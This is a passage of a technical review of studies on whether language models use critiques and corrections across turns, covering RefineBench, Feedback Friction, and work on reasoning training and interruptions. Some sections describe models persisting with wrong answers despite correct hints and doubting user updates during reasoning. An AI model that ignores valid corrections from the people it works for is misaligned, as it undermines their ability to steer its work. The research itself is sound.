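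| Model | First answer | No critique | With critiques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 22.7 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 2.7 | 1.6 | 44.8 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 5.8 | 5.2 | 53.2 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 6.2 | 3.7 | 57.6 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 6.5 | 6.6 | 59.3 |
| Llama 1B | 0.0 | – | 1.8 |
| Llama 3B | 0.9 | – | 20.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |
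| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 5.8 | 64.9 |

Even the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 22 points with critiques, while its score fell slightly without them. Only the smallest Llama gained almost nothing from critiques. Llama models might need a minimum size, somewhere between 1 and 3 billion parameters, to benefit from them, but a score that requires every checklist item to be right could produce the same result even if there is no minimum.

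Among the distilled models, scores rise with size, but each increase is smaller than the last. The gain is 22 points from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, 8 points from 7 to 14 billion, 4 points from 14 to 32 billion, and 2 points from 32 to 70 billion. The last gain could be chance, and it also involves a switch from Qwen to Llama.

Llama 3.1's score rises 40 points between 8 and 70 billion parameters, but there are no models in between, so we can't tell where the increase happens. The score then falls 5 points at 405 billion. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so I wouldn't make much of the decline, but nearly six times as many parameters clearly brought no improvement.

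Differences between families are larger. Qwen3-30B Instruct reached 89.5%, almost 25 points more than the largest Llama, although it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, reached 73.5%.

By the fifth turn, ten of the 16 commercial models scored above 90, but only one of the eight open models with at least 70 billion parameters did (DeepSeek-R1, with 91.4%). That makes 11 of 24, which doesn't support Lee and colleagues' statement that most open models of that size, along with commercial models, score above 90 by then. Qwen3-30B Instruct's score of 89.5% also contradicts the summary of an earlier version of the paper, which said that open models below 70 billion parameters show "a persistent inability to incorporate feedback".

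Size makes even less difference among the distilled models when partly correct answers get credit. At the fifth turn, the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models both met 75.8% of checklist items on average, and the 70-billion-parameter model met 76.8%. The larger models gave more answers that met every item, but their remaining answers met fewer items on average.

### Losing what was already right

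The critique lists only failed items, so a model can lose credit by damaging parts of its answer that the critique doesn't mention. This seems to have happened to Llama 3.1 70B. Between the second and third turns, its share of perfect answers rose from 43.2% to 59.2%, but the average share of items met fell from 83.4% to 81.7%, so some answers must have got worse. The average then rose to 87.7% and fell again to 85.2%.

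One possible reason is that the model sometimes replied to a short critique with only the missing passage. GPT-4.1 grades only the latest reply, so everything the model left out would count as a failure. The next critique would then be long, and the model would write a full answer again. The average scores fit this explanation but can't confirm it.

Newer models have similar trouble. Yen and colleagues found it especially common on tasks with several criteria per answer and less common in programming, where the DeepSeek and Qwen models were more likely than the others to resubmit the same failed program. Resubmitting a program unchanged makes no use of the feedback, but a model that breaks something else may have understood it.

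### Reasoning models and ordinary models

RefineBench includes several reasoning models that can be compared with an ordinary model of the same size or from the same company:

| Ordinary model | Turn five | Reasoning model | Turn five | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 89.5 | Qwen3-30B Thinking | 77.5 | Same base model and size |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7 | R1-distilled Llama 70B | 59.3 | Same size, but the distilled model started from Llama 3.3 |
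| GPT-4o | 70.5 | o1 | 90.9 | Same company only |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.5 | GPT-5 | 79.0 | Same company only |

The Qwen models are the most closely matched pair, and the Llama models are reasonably close. In both pairs, the reasoning model did worse with critiques. The OpenAI comparisons conflict with each other and are weak evidence about reasoning training, because the models may also differ in size, data and much else.

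But the test may have put reasoning models at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues limited them to 10,000 tokens, and a model's chain of reasoning normally counts towards such a limit. A model that reasons for too long can run out of tokens before it finishes its answer, and would then fail most of the checklist.

The paper doesn't report how often this happened, but one can look for signs of it in the scores. The average share of items met by the imperfect answers at turn five is

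$$100\times\frac{\text{Acc}_5 - \text{Pass}_5}{100 - \text{Pass}_5}.$$

This comes to 51% for GPT-4.1 but 10% for GPT-5, and to 66% for Qwen3-30B Instruct but 21% for the Thinking version. A complete answer with a few faults should meet far more than 10% of its checklist, so many of GPT-5's failures were probably empty or cut off. Its first answers follow the same pattern. More of them were perfect than GPT-4.1's (27.5% against 23.4%), but they met fewer checklist items on average (53.4% against 67.9%).

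If unfinished answers met no checklist items, and each reasoning model's other failed answers met the same share of items as its ordinary counterpart's, a rough calculation suggests that Qwen3-30B Thinking would have left about 15% of its answers unfinished and passed 91% of the rest, slightly more than the Instruct version. GPT-5 would have left about 17% unfinished and passed 95% of the rest, about the same as GPT-4.1. This comparison favors the reasoning models, since they probably ran out of tokens on the hardest problems. Still, the token limit could explain most or all of the gap in both pairs.

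It explains less of the gap between the Llama models. The distilled model's imperfect answers met 43% of their items, not far below the 51% for Llama 3.1 70B. The same calculation raises the distilled model's score from 59% to about 63%, still six points short of Llama 3.1 70B's. Training on R1's solutions may have made the distilled model worse at following requests, though its different starting model could also be responsible.

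*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) later avoided the problem of mismatched models by testing the same Qwen3 models, of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning switched on and off. It used IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions that a program can check. Reasoning lowered the share of prompts passed by 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points, much less than the 12-point gap between the two Qwen models in RefineBench. Four models from another family, Hunyuan, improved overall with reasoning.

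The average changes are small, but 10 to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. With reasoning on, the Qwen models got better at requirements that involve planning the whole answer, such as those about structure, and worse at those that call for exact wording in one place. Senthil Kumar did not test critiques, but if the pattern carries over to them, reasoning should help more when a critique asks for a reorganized essay than when it asks for an exact phrase.

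### GPT-4.1 as the judge

The choice of judge could also affect the comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, because GPT-4.1 graded its own answers and had helped write many of the checklists. But o3-mini and Claude Opus 4.1 both scored above 98%, so GPT-4.1 did not give high scores only to its own answers. A bias toward its own answers also would not explain the gap between the two Qwen models.

A greater concern is that GPT-4.1 may have accepted wrong answers. In a check on 100 answers with one checklist item each, it agreed with human experts 90% of the time. The grading prompt contains the problem, the model's answer and the checklist, but not the reference answer. For the marble problem, GPT-4.1 would have to work out whether 3/10 is right. Its own first answers met the full checklist on fewer than a quarter of all problems. A score of 98% therefore means that GPT-4.1 found nothing missing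 in 98% of the answers, some of which may still be wrong.

### Revising with no list or half a list

In the self-correction test, models could revise as many times as in the main test but received no critique, and they could stop when they found nothing left to improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score at turn five, 31.3%, up from 29.5% at turn one. Across all 34 models, changes in score between those turns ranged from a 2.5-point loss to a 2.6-point gain. With critiques, scores rose by 22 to 85 points, so extra attempts alone can't explain those gains.

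DeepSeek-R1 gained 83 points with critiques and lost 0.1 without them. Its chains of reasoning became 70% shorter after the first turn when it had no critique. In one example, it tried several approaches to a probability problem in the first turn, but by the third it mostly checked that its earlier solution was consistent and concluded that no real changes were needed. Allowing Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason for longer improved its answers but did not make it much better at correcting them over several turns.

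Lee and colleagues then gave two models the entire checklist without telling them which items they had failed:

| | No checklist | Whole checklist | Failed items only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |

Showing models the requirements accounted for about two thirds of the gain from critiques over revising with no information. Identifying which requirements the answer had failed added another 19 to 22 points. This supports the suspicion that many first answers failed because the model didn't have the grader's requirements. A model may be able to find its own mistakes fairly well once it has them.

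*Writer-R1* (2026) describes a similar procedure for creative and other open-ended writing. A small model, RubricGen-4B, produces the criteria, and the writer model revises its draft until it reaches 90% of the maximum score, with a limit of four revisions. Six writer models improved with this feedback. A draft can therefore pass with a minor fault that would make it fail under RefineBench's Pass score.

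In RefineBench's last setting, the critique covers only half of the checklist, rounded down, which would be three of the seven items for the marble problem. Models reliably fixed the listed faults but made little progress on the others. Both kinds of item belong to the same answer and get the same number of revisions, so a general improvement in the answer would have raised both. This is good evidence that the models were acting on the critique, although some of the unlisted requirements may have been impossible to guess.

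## Feedback Friction: correct hints that models fail to use

On RefineBench, the best models met almost every requirement once they had a list of what their answers lacked. *FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder test, in which the critic knows the right answer but may only give hints, so the model still has to solve the problem. Even strong models left some problems unsolved after ten attempts. The researchers call this shortfall feedback friction and attribute most of it to models resisting correct critiques, but much of it may be due to models being unable to solve the problems.

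### Ten attempts and an informed critic

A model called the solver answers a question. If the answer is wrong, the solver gets feedback and tries again, with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them in the prompt. The loop ends when the solver answers correctly or has made ten attempts.

The solvers were Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, a setting in which it reasons at length before answering. There were nine tasks:

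- two sets of mathematics problems, AIME 2024 (from an American school competition) and MATH-500
- two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA
- three multiple-choice tests, MMLU and MMLU Pro (many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science)
- multiplying two five-digit numbers, in ordinary arithmetic and in base 16

Jiang and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback. In the simplest, the solver was told only that its answer was wrong. In the second, the solver saw the right answer and wrote a critique of its own attempt. In the third, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the critique from the same information. The critic also had a worked solution, but only for mathematics, GPQA and multiplication.

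The critic had instructions not to reveal the answer, and a filter replaced any mention of it with "[masked]". This keeps the solver from copying the answer, but it also limits how much a critique can help. If a solver has never learned the fact that a trivia question asks for, it can't work out the answer from a hint. The filter may also remove useful text, such as a 12 in an earlier step of a mathematics problem whose answer is 12.

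### The target accuracy

Jiang and colleagues compare each result with a *target accuracy*, the score of an ideal model that makes full use of all the feedback. They don't give a formula, but they say that poor critiques lower the target. The natural reading is

$$T = A + (1 - A)\,r,$$

where $A$ is the share of problems solved after ten attempts and $r$ is the share of the unsolved ones that had a good critique. Suppose a solver gets 80 of 100 problems right, and the critiques were poor for 5 of the other 20. Then $r$ is 15/20 and the target is 95%.

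On this reading, the distance to the target is $(1-A)r$, the share of problems that someone has judged to be failures despite a good critique. The target is therefore not independent evidence of resistance. Using this target also assumes that a good hint makes any problem solvable, which isn't true for people either.

### Results

Scores rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. The best models ended 15 to 25 points below the target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. The exact size of the AIME gap is uncertain because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The gap there is about five to seven problems, and a score of 80% has a standard error of about 7 points.

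The text of the critiques clearly helped. The table shows how many more points the Llama models scored with GPT-4.1 mini's critiques than when they learned only that they were wrong:

| | AIME | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 | +26.7 | +6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +33.3 | +13.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +26.7 | +10.6 |

Both conditions allow ten attempts, so extra tries can't explain the difference. With written critiques, Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA. When told only that an answer was wrong, it still reached about 86% on GPQA, but those questions have four options, so a model can improve by guessing again.

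Both Claude models became almost perfect at ordinary multiplication. In base 16, no solver got above 20%.

### Sorting the remaining errors

To find out why problems stayed unsolved, Jiang and colleagues had another OpenAI model, o4-mini, read the Claude models' attempts and the critiques. It put the failures down to these causes (in %):

| | Claude 3.7: resistance | Claude 3.7: poor critique | With thinking: resistance | With thinking: poor critique |
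| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6 | 28.0 | 62.8 | 30.8 |
| TriviaQA | 72.4 | 25.0 | 71.7 | 28.3 |
| GPQA | 100 | 0 | 85.7 | 14.3 |
| AIME | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The rest were other problems, such as an ambiguous question or an answer in the wrong format.

One poor critique was for a question about a homeowner who had missed two insurance payments before her house burned down. According to the answer key, the insurer still had to pay. GPT-4.1 mini had the key, but it wrote that an insurer's duty to pay usually depends on the premiums, which pointed the solver away from the right option.

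The percentages for GPQA and AIME are based on very few problems. For instance, 85.7% and 14.3% correspond to six problems and one problem out of seven.

Two people also labelled a sample of 50 errors per task, though AIME is unlikely to have had 50 unsolved problems to sample. They agreed with o4-mini's labels 96% of the time and with GPT-4.1 mini's 78% of the time, so o4-mini was the better choice. This agreement shows that people and o4-mini apply the labels in the same way, but not that the labels distinguish a solver that ignores a critique from one that tries to follow it and fails. The prompt defined resistance as a failure "to incorporate feedback properly", which fits both.

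The prompt included a separate label for problems too complicated for the solver. The published table merges six labels into three, and Jiang and colleagues don't say which of the three includes the "too complicated" cases. If they were counted under "other", o4-mini hardly ever attributed failures to inability, which would support the resistance account. If they were counted under resistance, the table can't be used to distinguish resistance from inability.

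Some resistance to feedback may be justified. The paper's example is a question about which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution (the Green Revolution). Llama 4 Scout answered wheat and cited Norman Borlaug's work on high-yielding varieties. The critique hinted that another cereal came first, but Scout kept its answer. Most histories do start the Green Revolution with Borlaug's wheat in Mexico, so the answer key is probably wrong.

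### Two sampling remedies

Jiang and colleagues then tried to stop the Llama 4 models from repeating their old answers. Raising the temperature by 0.15 each round made the answers more varied but hardly more accurate. Combining this with *rejection sampling* worked better. In this method, the solver writes 25 answers per round, and a program removes any the solver has already tried and picks one of the rest at random. If none are left, the program picks one of the 25 anyway.

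Rejection sampling raised scores on all four tasks tested, but never to the target. On multiple-choice questions, the improvement doesn't necessarily mean the model used the critique, because it can reach the right answer by eliminating wrong options without any understanding.

The remaining failures are the study's best evidence for something like resistance. A GPQA question has only three wrong options, so a solver that is wrong ten times must have repeated itself at least seven times (unless it sometimes gave no readable answer). With this method, it can repeat itself only if all 25 samples in that round contain options it has already tried. So on a few questions the solver wrote about 175 answers without naming the remaining option, even at high temperatures, although choosing a different letter takes no scientific reasoning.

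A solver may also repeat a wrong answer without resisting the critique. The prompt shows the solver its old answers and the critiques, then ends with a request to answer the question again. It contains no instruction to change the answer or follow the critique. A solver that works through the problem afresh and makes the same mistake will pick the same letter.

### Confidence, familiarity and difficulty

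The paper's results on confidence depend on how confidence is measured. One measure, the average probability the solver gave to the tokens of its first answer, predicted whether that answer was right but not how much the critiques helped.

The other measure was *semantic entropy*. The solver writes 50 answers to the same prompt, and the researchers group those that reach the same final answer. If $p_i$ is the probability of group $i$, the entropy is

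$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Entropy is 0 if all 50 answers agree and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two. Feedback closed almost none of the gap to a perfect score where entropy was close to 0, and 40 to 80% of the gap where entropy was higher.

The abstract of one version of the paper lists overconfidence among the causes ruled out, but in the NeurIPS abstract Jiang and colleagues write that confidence predicts resistance, which fits the entropy results. However, the prompt for the 50 answers already includes the critique, so a solver that repeats its old mistake in nearly all of them has by definition not taken up the critique. The entropy result shows that many failures are consistent and not just bad luck, but it doesn't explain them.

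Feedback Friction used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each PopQA subject appeared in Llama 3.3's training data. It found no consistent relationship between these estimates and the model's failure to use correct hints.

Feedback Friction's test of difficulty was narrow. Scout started at 2.2% accuracy on five-digit multiplication and 0.9% on six-digit, and it improved more on the six-digit problems. Both problem types use the same method, so the result does little to rule out difficulty as a cause of failure on AIME or GPQA.

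Jiang and colleagues also argue that no set of questions was hard for every model, because the three Llama models failed on largely different ones. But on MMLU Pro, the models shared far more failures than chance would predict. Each model failed on roughly 90 of about 1,190 questions, so if the failures were unrelated, all three would be expected to fail on fewer than one question. They all failed on 30, out of the 163 that at least one of them failed. So some questions were harder for every model, or had a wrong answer key or a poor critique. The failures look independent only on five-digit multiplication, with one shared failure among 141, as one would expect from slips in arithmetic.

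### Resistance or inability

One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. The task was to find the probability that a random point inside a rectangle with centre O is closer to O than to any corner. Scout treated the region around O as a rectangle with sides half as long, and answered 1/4. The critique gave the correct boundary, which is made of the perpendicular bisectors between O and the corners and is generally slanted.

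We can cut the rectangle into four quarters, each with O at one corner and a corner of the big rectangle diagonally opposite. The bisector between those two points passes through the center of the quarter, and any line through a rectangle's center cuts it in half, so the answer is 1/2.

When asked whether it had updated its understanding, Scout said yes and correctly restated the point about slanted lines. On its second attempt, it started by drawing the bisectors, but then went wrong, called the region a square and answered 1/4 again. Feedback Friction presents this as a correction that the model acknowledged without changing its behaviour. But Scout did start from the critique. It lacked the geometry needed for the next step, which the critique didn't supply.

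Across all tasks, the solvers answered more than 95% of the time that they understood the feedback, and more than 96% of the time that they would change their view. Chat models readily answer yes, so this is weak evidence of either. It would be stronger if the solvers had answered no when given a critique written for another problem.

Base-16 multiplication is clearer evidence of inability. The filter hid only the final sum, so the critique still contained the partial products. In the paper's example, 69837 × 17635, the critic's solution lists the product of 69837 with each digit of 17635, and the solver only has to add them up. For ordinary multiplication, the filter hid the partial products as well, and both Claude models still did almost perfectly, so they evidently can follow this kind of critique when they are good at the arithmetic. A useful control would have been to ask the solvers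 to add the same base-16 numbers with no earlier attempt in the prompt.

Jiang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 answer each of 1,189 MMLU Pro questions 100 times without feedback, and on 257 of them it was right at most about a tenth of the time. With feedback, it solved 70% of those 257, so it could often use the critiques. But the 257 also include about 78 of the 103 questions that it never solved even with feedback. The failures were thus concentrated where base capability was weakest, though a model can also be wrong 100 times because it is highly confident in a false answer.

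### Old answers in the prompt

A third possibility is that a model repeats its old answer simply because the text is there to copy. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested this by giving six small tool-calling models a prompt that contained a failed call and its error message. The models copied the failed call token for token in 19% of cases. Conviction can't be the reason, because none of them would have written that exact call without seeing it first. Most of the effect came from the call's presence in the prompt, and replacing the error message with a neutral one hardly changed it.

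In *In-Place Feedback*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) separated several kinds of failure in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used logic puzzles in which the model fills in a grid, such as who lives in which house. The critique gave the right value for up to four wrong cells, for example that House 1 belongs to Eric and not Alice, so the model only had to copy it. Over ten rounds, the models kept more than 90% of their correct cells, but they became less likely to make the corrections they were given. They also eventually fixed fewer than 10% of the wrong cells that the critique didn't mention, which they had to work out from the corrections.

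Choi and colleagues then had GPT-5-mini write the correction directly into the model's answer and delete whatever depended on the mistake. The model continued from there, without the earlier conversation. In a control, the model got the same edited answer in a new message, with the earlier conversation still in the prompt. After nine rounds of feedback, the models had solved this share of the problems (in %):

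| | Ordinary critique | Edited answer, old conversation kept | Edited answer, old conversation removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| MATH, Gemma 3 4B | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| GPQA, Gemma 3 4B | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |

On GPQA, most of the improvement came from the edit. GPT-5-mini made the local correction for these small models, so they had probably struggled to make it themselves. On MATH, the edit alone made little difference, and most of the improvement came from continuing without the old conversation. The method would probably work better with a careful human editor, because only 41% of GPT-5-mini's edits to Gemma's MATH answers were appropriate.

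### A similar test at Google DeepMind

Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, giving three Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5 hard mathematics, programming, visual puzzles and other reasoning problems. The critic again knew the answer but revealed it in only about 0.3% of cases. All four models left many problems unsolved after several rounds, though larger Gemini models tended to do better. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro started with almost the same score on the mathematics problems, yet GPT-5 gained more from the critiques, so a model's first score doesn't fully determine how much it gains.

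Feedback Friction gives an example in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find the leading behaviour of a differential equation's solution far from the origin. Flash answered $-1/(x-t)$, but the expected answer was $1 + 1/\sqrt{x-t}$. The critic objected to the assumption that the solution becomes small, and Flash replied that it should stick with its answer. After a second hint, it repeated the answer without any reasoning. The first reply clearly shows resistance, but the second is less clear because that hint only suggested adding a smaller correction term to $-1/(x-t)$, which wouldn't change the leading behaviour.

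A training experiment gives better evidence that inability only partly explains why models fail to use correct hints. Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on mathematics problems with either a single attempt per problem or several attempts with critiques in between. Both methods raised first-attempt scores by about the same amount, but only the model trained with critiques pulled further ahead as it received more feedback in the test. If the original model had lacked only mathematical skill, both methods should have helped about equally in later rounds too.

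### Correct answers and small models

In Jiang's experiment, a solver never gets feedback on a correct answer, so its score can't fall. That is reasonable for a study of good critiques, but it hides the effect of wrong feedback. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested this by telling a chemistry model that its answers were wrong whether they were or not. The model abandoned 22 to 32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. If it had started with 40 right answers out of 100, it would have lost 9 to 13 and gained about 4. Jiang's rule would record only the gain. The model readily changed its answers but rarely found the right one without a hint, so low scores after feedback don't necessarily mean that a model resists changing its answers.

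Jiang and colleagues also tested no small models. All three Llama solvers have at least 70 billion total parameters, although the Llama 4 models use only 17 billion at a time. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size. The results suggest a ceiling for large models from early 2025, but they can't show whether models below a certain size fail to use critiques.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues did compare a large and a small model, though on fixing particular faults and not on solving hard problems. The figures are percentages of faults fixed:

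| | Without feedback | With feedback | Fraction of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial faults, large model | 86.3 | 95.6 | 68% |
| Artificial faults, small model | 42.7 | 77.9 | 61% |
| Natural conversations, large model | 70 | 89 | 63% |
| Natural conversations, small model | 26 | 53 | 36% |

The large model fixed nearly all the artificial faults after receiving comments on them, which is evidence against a general resistance to feedback. The small model gained more points in both settings because it had more to fix. As a share of the possible improvement, its gain was nearly as large as the large model's on artificial faults but much smaller in natural conversations.

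## How reasoning training changes the response to corrections

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which kept its wrong answer to the differential equation after a correct hint, is a reasoning model, and its training may partly explain why it didn't change its answer. Reasoning training usually rewards a model for answering a question correctly, and rarely for revising an answer well. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) describes the usual reward signal as a single bit per attempt, recording only whether the final answer is correct.

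### One training step

DeepSeek-R1's developers used a method called group relative policy optimization. In each step, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The answer's *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The step makes every token of an answer slightly more likely if the answer's advantage is positive, and slightly less likely if it is negative.

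Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the model noticed and corrected a false start in one of the right answers, the training update also makes it more likely to notice and correct false starts in future. This practice could make a model better at using critiques.

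But the prompt contained only the question. In the earlier notation, the step adjusts $\pi(x_0 \mid t)$, the distribution of first answers, and never samples from $\pi(x_1 \mid t, x_0, f)$, the distribution of revisions after a critique. The same parameters produce both, so the model can get better or worse at using critiques, but only as a side effect. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, even though a critique would help most on such questions.

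Finished products also go through other training, some of it on conversations, so the argument applies only to this stage.

There is good evidence that reasoning models correct themselves more often as they work. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in roughly 21 to 55% of reasoning models' responses, compared with 3 to 15% of comparison models' responses. But further training can easily reduce this behavior. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Qwen3-8B at first used phrases such as "wait" in every chain of reasoning. After training on another model's chains, which rarely contained such phrases, it used them in only 13% of its own.

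### Repeating the same answer

In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics questions with one attempt per question. They then gave it five attempts at each new question, telling it only to try again after each wrong answer. In about 70% of the cases where it failed all five attempts, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

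In every pair of published models compared before and after reinforcement learning, the share of answers that were new fell after training. It dropped from 78.0 to 65.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model and from 38.0 to 15.4% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Models may copy old answers simply because they are in the prompt, but that was equally possible before training, so copying alone can't explain the drop.

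Their explanation is that training concentrates probability on fewer answers. If a model gives answer $y$ with probability $q(y)$, two independent answers agree with probability

$$\sum_y q(y)^2 \;\ge\; e^{-H},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answers. With three possible answers at 50, 30 and 20%, five attempts all agree about 3% of the time. If training moves the probabilities to 90, 5 and 5%, they all agree 59% of the time. This is helpful when the favourite answer is right. When it's wrong, the model is stuck with it, unless it takes the feedback into account. The calculation assumes that it doesn't, so it explains why a model that ignores feedback repeats itself more after training, but not why it ignores the feedback.

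Liu, Wang and colleagues then trained the same models on whole conversations, in which the model had up to five attempts per question and was told "try again" after each failure. They also tried rewarding later successes less and penalizing repeated answers. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model solved within five attempts. The training did not include MMLU.

| | Mathematics: untrained | One attempt in training | Up to five | MMLU: untrained | One attempt in training | Up to five |
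| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.9 | 74.8 | 83.6 | 52.3 | 43.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 52.3 | 79.7 | 88.5 | 75.2 | 66.8 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.4 | 85.1 | 93.0 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.8 | 86.7 | 92.2 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 82.8 |

On MMLU, two of the models got worse with ordinary training, and all four did much better with conversations. This suggests that ordinary training can harm a model and that conversations can repair the harm, but some of the gain may just be better guessing, because MMLU questions, like those in GPQA, have only four options.

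The size of the benefit is also disputed. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, object that the earlier study scored models trained on single attempts by their independent answers, but scored the other models by their conversations. The objection is fair for the headline gain of up to 14%. In a further comparison that gave every model five turns of conversation, the relative advantage was a little over 6%.

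Liu, Song and colleagues ran their own test with the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on single attempts worked as well as training on conversations when the model was tested over eight turns, and better when it gave eight independent answers. They conclude that such tasks don't require training on conversations.

However, Liu, Song and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for these tests. Eight independent answers at that setting should be nearly identical, so their score is effectively the score for the first attempt. If so, the model trained on single attempts gained almost nothing from seven more turns, while the model trained on conversations started lower and gained enough from them to catch up. This reading fits the first study better than their own conclusion does.

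The conversation-trained model probably does poorly on the first turn because its reward was as high for a late success as for an early one. Cutting the reward to 0.63 for a success on the second turn and 0.5 for one on the third removed most of the difference.

All of these results come from giving models only a general message such as "try again". Because such a message contains no advice, the results show whether a model will change its answer, but not whether it can follow advice on how to change it.

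### Corrections during reasoning

A reasoning model can work on a problem for several minutes, and a user may spot a mistake or change the task before it finishes. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested this by stopping a model partway through its reasoning, inserting an update and letting it continue. For mathematics, they first changed a number or condition in the original problem, then used the update to restore it. For programming, the update changed details such as the allowed range of a variable. The model always needed the update to get the right answer.

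The main tests used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small, each with a system prompt warning that updates might come. Accuracy still fell by up to 60% when the update came late.

In one programming problem, a jury scores bands from 0 to $y$, and the update changed the range to 1 to $y$. The model reread the problem, noticed that the original range started at 0, and went back and forth about which was right. Wu and colleagues call this *self-doubt*, although the model doubts the update. When the update came 30% of the way through, self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the new errors. It was rare in GPT-OSS, so reasoning training doesn't necessarily cause it.

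Wu and colleagues reduced the loss by inserting a few sentences after the update, written in the model's own voice, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user and would now revise its reasoning. This removed all of the loss on the two easier mathematics sets, but only part of it on competition mathematics and programming. So on the easier problems, the models had been able to use the correction but had not accepted it.

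The position of the update may explain why, since a model's chain of thought normally contains only its own text, and text there that contradicts the question is usually a mistake. Putting the update in a new user message worked better than inserting it into the chain without the added sentences, but slightly worse than inserting it with them.

Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters responded appropriately to updates, but the smallest model, with 1.7 billion, did much worse than it did without an interruption, even on school mathematics.

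Wu and colleagues did not test models without reasoning training, which have no long chain of reasoning to interrupt. Their results reveal a weakness of reasoning models, but can't show that the same models responded better to corrections before the training.

### Following instructions

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reasoning training. They added requests to 420 mathematics problems, such as to avoid commas, answer in Chinese or end with a certain phrase, and used a program to check whether each response met all of them. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met all the requests in 50.7% of its responses.

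They then trained four Qwen2.5 models themselves, by imitation of a stronger model's chains, by reinforcement learning, or by one and then the other. The table gives the percentage of responses that met every request:

| | Before | Imitation | Imitation, then reinforcement | Reinforcement only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
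| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 9.8 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.9 |

Every score fell, but only the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model clearly got worse, since a score near 10% on 420 problems has a standard error of about 1.5 points. All four models also followed few requests at the start, so their scores had little room to fall. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about models that were already good at following requests.

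Models seem to follow requests less reliably when their chains of thought are longer. Fu and colleagues gave a small R1-distilled model more reinforcement learning with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, it met all the requests in 19.1% of cases and averaged 28.7% on mathematics tests. With a limit of 8,000, it met them all in only 14.3% of cases but averaged 39.8% on the tests. They suspect that a long chain puts too much text between the request and the answer. When they repeated the request at the end of the chain, Qwen3-32B's score for meeting requests rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

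A critique also comes before the reasoning chain, so a model could lose track of it in the same way. This seems more likely for critiques of style than of substance. A model can solve a problem without considering comma placement, but if the critique identifies a wrong sign in the second equation, the model has to address it in its reasoning. Fu and colleagues did not test either kind of critique.

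### Reasoning models and ordinary models

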